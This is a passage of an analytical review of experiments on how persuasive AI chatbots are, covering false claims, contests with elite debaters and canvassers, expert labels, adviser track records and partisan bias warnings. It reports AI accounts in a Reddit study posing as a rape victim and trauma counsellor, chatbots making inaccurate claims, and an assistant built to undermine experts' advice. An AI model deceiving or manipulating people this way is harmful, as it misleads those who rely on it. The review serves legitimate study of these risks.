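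It is unclear whether the false claims themselves help to persuade. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to use made-up information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made many more false claims might have been more or less persuasive.

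The researchers also compared the conditions in each experiment. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They think this suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive methods rather than the reason they work.

False claims seem to be no more persuasive than true ones, but they could be equally persuasive. Few participants are likely to have looked anything up during a nine-minute chat, and a false statistic that nobody checks can be just as convincing as a true one. If false claims are equally persuasive, a chatbot with five accurate facts could become more persuasive by adding five invented ones. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign true and false claims to otherwise identical conversations.

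In the election experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to stay factual. This held across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that it reflects imbalances in what the models "know", but a politically biased fact-checking system could, in principle, produce the same pattern. The less accurate side had no obvious advantage in the United States. The share of people planning to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, and the share planning to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to the pro-Harris one.

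### How long the effects lasted and who took part

A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study, and about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' work. Vargiu and Nai see this as an answer to critics who expected the changes to vanish. It would also fit Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that opinions last longer when people reach them by weighing arguments. But neither study had a comparison group persuaded by a cue alone, such as a trusted name, so we can't say whether a third is more than would have remained in such a group.

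All of these participants were members of the public, and none of the experiments looked at officials. The British sample came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and did not represent the country. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. Fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and assuming that they had kept their original opinions made no real difference to the results either.

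A harder problem to correct for is that all the participants had agreed to talk to an AI and were being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot, so the effects may not carry over to ordinary use. In the election experiments, according to Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Their opinions still moved, but without a group that didn't know, we can't tell how much further they would have moved if the chatbot had hidden its purpose.

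## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The British study compared chatbots with a control group, so it did not test whether a skilled human would have been more persuasive. Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments involving 53,977 participants in total and found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall. The AI in those experiments had many roles, including virtual assistant, robot journalist and AI doctor, so the result is not specific to language models.

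Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, asked the same question about language models alone. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and kept seven that compared a model directly with human persuaders, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations. If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be less than half a point, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

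The average came from very different experiments. In five of the 12 comparisons the model was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven the participants read a single message and couldn't reply. In one of the studies, conducted in late 2022, Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues compared short messages by those two models with messages by lay people, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. In another, GPT-4 debated participants online and could be more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal information about the participants, according to Dolan (2025) in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*.

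To work out which features affected persuasiveness, Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the model, topic and format together. They found that models were more persuasive in conversations than in single messages. But in the same analysis they also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and 12 comparisons are too few to support either result.

Most of the human persuaders in this literature had no special skill. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the open model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. But raters can award a debate to one side without changing their own opinion, so a win doesn't show that the model persuaded them.

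### The human persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments designed to give humans the best possible chance against AI. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers released the paper in June 2026 and later revised it under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of them work, supported the project.

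In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. The stances included raising the state pension age, keeping the monarchy and allowing more immigrants. A website then matched each participant live with either an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation of two to ten turns, which typically took 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI was one of six commercial models, instructed to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British study. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

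The first human group was 132 ordinary people recruited from Prolific with no preparation. The second was selected through a tournament, an idea borrowed from forecasting, where some amateurs consistently do better than their peers. Over three weeks, 1,154 people competed in four rounds, and the best 87 went through to the main experiment.

The third group was 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose by vote the ten issues they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same ones. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and held about five practice conversations. On top of hourly pay, they earned a bonus averaging £8.50 per conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best of them won £1,000.

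In the third experiment, the human persuaders were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the debaters, but didn't get the debaters' bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
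|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Skill helped the humans, since the debaters' effect was nearly double that of random laypeople. But the gap between the AI and the debaters was larger than the gap between the debaters and the laypeople.

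The number of people who changed sides matters more for a vote. Among participants who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out more opposed to the stance, perhaps partly because they had more room to move. It was also slightly larger among people with low knowledge of the issue (7.0 points) than among those with high knowledge (5.4 points).

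No individual human was clearly better than the AI either. The best was a debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about four points below the AI. Each debater had only around 20 conversations, so chance would make some raw scores far too high or too low. To correct for this, the researchers' model moved each score towards its group's average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were statistically significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results on average.

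### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for a rematch after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

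The debaters learned from this, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead in that experiment.

The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly human reply length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that wrote about 51 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before answering. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

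Because the researchers randomly assigned this constraint, we can be fairly confident that the AI needed its long, fast replies to win. It is less clear why the extra length helped, but Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is information density. The constraint cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Participants also rated the constrained AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

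Their own numbers don't entirely fit this explanation, however. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which implies that they went from about three to fewer than five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should still have been clearly more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made up the difference in some way that nobody measured.

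The AI's loss of its lead has another possible explanation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

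Hackenburg and colleagues' participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but a reply of nearly 300 words in under a second is a strong hint that it came from an AI. They rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one, so some of them may have begun to argue back. It's uncertain how much this matters for politics, because Tomaino's participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people probably defend their views on immigration harder.

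The chat rules also limited the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The debaters typed about 34 words per minute, and people speak several times faster than that. Typing speed therefore accounts for part of the AI's advantage, and a contest by telephone or in person might be closer.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (Techdirt, 2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that if facts are what persuade people, this is good news about human reasonableness. That is right if the facts are true and people weigh them. But while some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, others were far less accurate. People also had little time to check 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds.

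Techdirt also expects AI to become even more persuasive as its knowledge and speed improve. More speed seems unlikely to help much, because replies already arrive almost instantly and people still have to read them.

### Real money for a charity

The fourth experiment measured donations. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action than at changing their opinions, so the AI's lead might have disappeared when people had to act.

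Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing model in the earlier experiments, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Afterwards, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2p and the canvassers by 6.4p. More people gave after talking to the AI (a difference of 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

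The June version of the paper describes the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers, while the revised version gives "more than 3x". Both ratios compare increases over the control group, so neither means that people who talked to the AI gave three times as much money. Such a ratio is also unstable when the smaller increase is close to zero, and the canvassers' increase could plausibly have been anything from 0 to 12.8p. If the control group had happened to give 3p more on average, the increases would have been 14.2p for the AI and 3.4p for the canvassers, and the ratio would have been above four. The gap between them would still have been 10.8p, which makes it the better figure to remember.

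Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, including the six it was not instructed to use. These ratings probably reflect how much participants enjoyed the conversation more than the AI's technique, since people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the paper overstates this result, because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. The money was also a bonus that participants had only just received. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends to a real action costing less than a pound, but we don't know whether it would hold for a monthly direct debit.

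### How far the results carry

Reactions to the paper differ. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls the results definitive in *Import AI 462* (2026) and concludes that AI is now better than humans at persuasion by text. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because Clark is talking about text conversations, while Linch counts everything from sales and diplomacy to building relationships and holding people's attention. Linch also gives a lot of weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far. But that could be because few people have long conversations with an AI that is trying to persuade them, in which case it is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

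Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce and hard to interpret. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing opinions. However, they also posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, so the experiment partly tested how well lies persuade people. The forum's users had also asked for arguments against their views, which most people don't do.

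Much of the opinion change also faded, whether an AI or a human had caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months after for the others. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on their donations. People may talk to an AI many times, though, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

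The people being persuaded were all members of the public paid to take part, and each talked to a stranger. This removed most of what makes a human source credible, because participants could not see a debater's championship title or a canvasser's badge, and they would never meet the persuader again. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom their audience already knows and trusts.

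This matters for lobbying. A lobbyist who has known a committee chair for ten years risks their reputation by lying, which is the kind of penalty Lupia and McCubbins had in mind. The anonymous AI in these experiments faced no such penalty. Officials also tend to know more about their subject than the public does. The AI's lead shrank only a little among better-informed participants, but even a well-informed member of the public knows much less than a specialist.

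### When only one side has the best model

Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a campaign or lobbying firm with the most capable AI could beat a rival with a stronger case. Their experiments didn't test this directly, because each participant heard from only one persuader arguing one side. As a rough guide, if the effects of two sides talking to the same person simply subtract, a side with AI would beat a side with elite debaters by 4.6 points and a side that never spoke to the person by about 13.

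On the same assumption, a random layperson who argues unopposed gains 4.7 points, about as much as the AI's lead over champion debaters. Reaching the listener when the other side doesn't is therefore worth at least as much as having the better advocate. Reaching people also costs money, whether the advocate is a human or an AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. AI would save campaigns money, but not enough for a poorly funded campaign to overwhelm a well-funded one.

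Few advocates will compete against AI without using it themselves. The debaters could not use AI-written text during their conversations, but a lobbyist can have a model draft her letters and prepare her for meetings. If both sides do this, the difference between their models is what matters. The strongest and weakest models in the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* were about seven percentage points apart, so a side with the weakest would be at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than a side with no advocate. Cheap access to AI could even narrow existing gaps, since small charities and public defenders can't afford teams of professional persuaders.

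Equal access would still leave power with the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. A company could serve both sides and still favour one, if its model argued slightly less well for the other. The customer would have trouble noticing such a small difference, since even with about 1,000 conversations for each human group, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the AI's lead only to within about 1.5 points either way.

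## Expert labels and track records

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments never learned who they were talking to, so the champion debaters got no benefit from their titles. Outside experiments, advisers usually state their expertise, and a company can call its chatbot an expert whether or not it is one. If people believe such claims, the same argument should be more persuasive when it is attributed to an expert.

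### One message under three labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author.

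Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Most participants believed the authorship label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one), but the labels made little difference to their opinions. Support rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

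Every group read a message, so some of the 9.74-point change may come from asking people the same question twice. This doesn't affect the comparison between labels, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest label effect. At the upper end of the interval, the human expert label would add nearly 3 points, or about 30% of the total change. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped people who hadn't believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. That result is hard to interpret because they dropped 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and people who doubted that a human wrote the message may also have doubted its contents.

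A more serious problem for the question of expertise is that both named authors were experts, so the experiment compares an AI with a human rather than an expert with a non-expert. The group with no label is not a good substitute for a non-expert source, since 39% of that group guessed that a human had written the message, 31% guessed an AI, and the rest weren't sure. The researchers also used expert endorsement as a technique in the messages, so even people who saw no label read about what experts thought.

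### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, is a better test of an expert label on an AI. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The adviser was a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" that developers had custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

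| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on any of these measures. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may already consider general chatbots competent in medicine, or that ChatGPT benefits from being familiar. Each participant also saw only one adviser, so nobody had a reason to compare a specialised system with a general one.

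The human nurse scored higher than both AI systems. But her lead over the AI nurse was about 10% of the scale on credibility and only about 5% on whether the patient should follow the advice. We also can't tell whether people preferred her for her expertise or her motives, because she scored higher on both.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.40 on whether the patient should follow it, and the surprising advice scored 3.12, a larger gap than the one between the human nurse and either AI. Surprising advice also scored lower on credibility, by 0.20 points in a low-risk case about diet and 0.48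 in the chest-pain case. People seem to check medical advice against what they already believe, which works badly when an expert knows something they don't.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of labels in practice, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the source. Participants were also deciding for an imaginary patient, and people may choose differently for themselves.

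### Weak arguments under a human name

Labels had a much larger effect in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to judge reasoning. 505 Americans each read 32 comments on news stories and rated their logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one of these, the commenter argued that Nepalese people should keep fearing snakes because that tradition had kept so many of them alive. Humans wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but participants saw one of four labels, or none.

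| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The label made no real difference to the scores of sound comments, which averaged about 3.84, but a human name made bad comments look nearly as good. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, as Petty and Cacioppo would expect of people who were relying on the source as a cue.

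These results may help explain why labels had so little effect in the policy experiment. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages and built them around evidence, so the messages probably resembled the sound comments more than the fallacious ones. The researchers think that logical, factual writing may be credible whoever wrote it, and that an AI label could reduce credibility more when the style is more personal and human-sounding.

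However, the size of the effect is surprising. A human label raised the rating of a fallacious comment by almost a full point compared with no label, even though most people presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabeled news comment. I would want to see a replication before relying on this result. The study also didn't measure opinion change, and a reader can think an argument is logical without agreeing with its conclusion.

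### When people are more open to an AI

An AI label can also help a persuader. In Tomaino's experiments, it made people argue back less. This advantage depends on having a conversation, and participants in the policy experiment only read a single message, which may be why the AI label didn't help there.

Jones and colleagues found no sign of this advantage in one of their experiments, where participants talked to an adviser and later guessed whether it was an AI. About half of those who had talked to a person thought it was an AI, and this group was about as likely to change their answer as those who thought it was human. Participants made these guesses after the conversation, so they are weaker evidence than Tomaino's random assignment.

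Some people may prefer an AI because they distrust human experts. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether, for example, they understood their health better than most doctors do. Those who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). Both correlations are weak, and ChatGPT got no such benefit. But they suggest that an expert label can attract some people and put others off, which an average across everyone can hide.

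The health experiment doesn't support another common explanation, that people think machines are neutral. Participants also read advice about freezing eggs to have children later, and they thought the AI systems' advice was just as politically biased as the nurse's.

### Advisers that are always wrong

A track record can demonstrate expertise in a way that a label cannot. Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI adviser's record over five conversations about questions with two possible answers. For the first four, the researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and instructed them to think critically.

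In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who ended up choosing the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
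| Participant was confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |
| Same, but with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Same, but with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | No | 19% | 16% |

When people saw the correct answers, they followed a good adviser much more often than a bad one. Without that feedback, the adviser's track record made no clear difference, and the bad adviser's 10-point lead in experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. This is worrying because people usually ask for advice about things they don't know, and often don't find out later whether it was right.

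Even the participants who saw four wrong answers in a row followed the adviser 61% of the time when they were unsure, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. An adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions should be as useful as one that is always right, since you can choose the other answer.

Participants were less clearly irrational in giving up answers they felt sure of. The questions were hard, and participants were wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident. When confident answers are wrong that often, it makes sense to listen to an adviser who disagrees. Their mistake was to give an adviser with a bad record as much weight as one with a good record, but without feedback they had little way to tell the two apart.

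In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and participants saw the correct answers. On the first question, before there was any record, people who disagreed with the adviser switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. By the last question, 90% followed GPT-5 if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. That conclusion is a little too strong, because GPT-5 was usually arguing for the truth on the first question but only half the time on the last. In a fairer comparison, the rate rose from 74% to 90% for the AI with a perfect record, so good performance may have earned it some extra trust.

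A good record hardly helped the human advisers. Those who had always been right persuaded 51% of people, compared with 45% for those who had been right half the time. But the advisers were ordinary participants arguing for an answer they had been given, and they sometimes defended a correct answer with bad reasoning, so this doesn't show that people ignore the records of human experts.

People also couldn't tell why an AI was wrong. Those who received feedback and had the consistently wrong adviser thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A bad record can therefore reduce both perceived expertise and perceived shared interests. This matters because a careless adviser may be reliable on easier questions, while a hostile one may be most dangerous on the questions where you trust it.

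Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects, although only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced". People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The first three experiments used American students who had no financial reason to get the answers right. Five short chats in one sitting are also very different from months of using the same assistant. An official who has worked with a system for a year might notice errors that these students missed, or might have stopped checking for them.

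### An assistant that contradicts experts

The people in those experiments had only one adviser. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested what happens when an AI contradicts human experts. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an AI assistant and answered both questions again.

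The assistant, based on GPT-5.4, used the same prepared arguments with everyone. It suggested that the experts had exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or telling people how to decide. It was warm with half of the participants, using greetings, praise and emojis. It tailored its explanations to people's jobs, studies or hobbies for half of the participants.

| Assistant's style | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
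|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive, while using both made it about as persuasive as using neither. The researchers suggest that a tailored but otherwise neutral assistant may have seemed inconsistent, and that praise or tailoring may have revealed an intention to persuade, but they didn't test either explanation. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra analogies may have distracted people from the arguments.

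None of this clearly affected the decision. In every group, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so people were not just answering at random the second time. A small fall in confidence may have been enough to change a yes to a no, or people may have rejected the budget because of the arguments while still respecting the experts.

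Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their experiment can't show this. The assistant spoke last and answered questions, while the experts gave one written assessment and couldn't reply. No group heard the same counterarguments from a person, and a human critic with the last word might have changed just as many decisions.

Their results on trust help separate expertise from motives, although one measure, "competent trust", has a misleading name. It comes from three statements: that the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest, and has integrity. These are closer to perceived shared interests than to perceived expertise. People who scored higher on this measure lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so people may have called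 the assistant honest because it had already convinced them.

### Why labels and records have different effects

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The human nurse's advantage was clearest in ratings of credibility and smaller when people said whether someone should follow the advice. In the flood experiment, the assistant's style changed confidence in the experts but not the decision. A study that measures only how credible a source seems may therefore exaggerate how much the source affects what people do. But the difference in measures can't explain all of the disagreement, because the policy experiment found no difference between labels even in ratings of accuracy.

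People's ability to check the argument also matters. Across their combined experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to persuade of a false claim as of a true one. When people were 90% confident, an AI arguing for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than one arguing for a false claim. Confident people probably knew enough to notice some of the bad arguments. The advantage for true claims disappeared with one-line hints, because there was no argument to examine.

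In the third experiment, both advisers gave reasons, but after feedback the one with a good record was 46 percentage points more persuasive than the one with a bad record. On the simple Bayesian account, an adviser's record should matter little when people can judge the adviser's reasons for themselves. Most participants evidently couldn't judge the reasons well enough to ignore who was giving them.

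Even if people do rely on the source, calling an AI an expert adds little, probably because they already assume it is one. In the earlier example of a chatbot that recommends a policy, the listener thought there was a 75% chance that it served her interests and expected it to be right 90% of the time. Her belief rose from 30% to 55%. An expert label that raised the expected accuracy to 95% would only take her to 59%, whereas learning that the chatbot is right just half the time would leave her at 30%.

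## Shared politics, national origin and warnings of bias

If people already assume that a chatbot knows its subject, they may care more about whose side it is on. On the Bayesian account, doubts about a source's motives limit how far it can persuade people, however expert it is. Such doubts about AI are now part of American politics. President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order in July 2025 to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government, while some left-wing organisers want people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether accusations of political bias make a chatbot less persuasive.

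### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

The experiment took place in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each of them held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Participants rated their agreement with one of these beliefs from 0 to 4 and then had a three-round conversation about it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

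Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems can have biases, that companies try to reduce them, and that ChatGPT's answers are helpful but not definitive. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In this group, Republicans read about left-leaning media and academic sources, and Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites.

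The fourth group read a similar warning along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

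| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI can have biases | about 1.2 | no clear loss |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The true loss from the strongest warning is probably between 16% and 40%. The shorter party warning was almost as effective, so the facts about Altman seem to have added little. The general warning about bias had no clear effect, perhaps because people mind a bias only when it runs against them. But it was also a weak warning, because it reassured people that companies were working on the problem.

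People who read the strongest warning still moved 72% as far as those who read no warning. The warning reduced complete changes of mind more. In the control group, 34.4% either ended up not agreeing at all with the mistaken belief or switched to the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

The 28% may also understate the warning's effect. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about their mistaken belief, so there was no comparison group without that conversation. The researchers had picked people who agreed with the belief at least moderately, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If this accounted for 0.3 points in every group, the conversation itself would have moved opinions by 0.90 points without the warning and 0.56 with it, a reduction of 38%.

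DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings contained only facts, but they gave Democrats and Republicans opposite impressions of the same model. The warnings made the model less persuasive to both parties. A critic could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive to either side by choosing which true facts to mention. The chatbot in this study was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the warnings left more people holding those beliefs.

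### How warned participants argued

A warning could reduce persuasion by making people either stop paying attention to a source they consider biased or engage with it and argue back. To find out which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model read the conversations in pairs and decide which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate round, which was more dismissive. Each conversation was compared about 30 times per trait, and the researchers converted the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

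People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the arguments. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's point that someone who feels threatened by a conclusion may think hard to resist it. It also looks like the reverse of Tomaino's result, in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. A party warning may restore some of the resistance people would show to a human opponent. However, we can't tell whether arguing protected people's opinions, because anyone less persuaded for another reason would also have had more to argue about.

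Participants who were warned of bias seem to have resisted ChatGPT as a whole, without working out which of its claims the supposed bias would affect. Some of them held beliefs that clash with their own party's position, such as Democrats who thought that tax cuts pay for themselves. The warning told these Democrats that ChatGPT leaned to the right, and ChatGPT then argued against a right-wing idea. A careful Bayesian would find a source more credible when it argues against its own leanings, but the warning reduced persuasion among participants like these too.

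The researchers found no clear difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI and people who didn't. People who said they knew the topic well reacted to the warning much like everyone else. But with only about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

People who read the strongest warning were also less supportive of policymakers using AI to learn about subjects outside their expertise. These participants were members of the public, and politicians who use chatbots may feel differently.

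### Trust in chatbots that share one's views

The warning experiment shows what happens when people think a chatbot is against them, but studies of chatbots that people think are on their side have mostly measured trust. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies with a total of 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Both conservatives and liberals put more trust in chatbots that shared their politics. In two of the studies, the researchers varied how similar the chatbot seemed to the participant, and greater similarity increased both trust and intention to use the chatbot.

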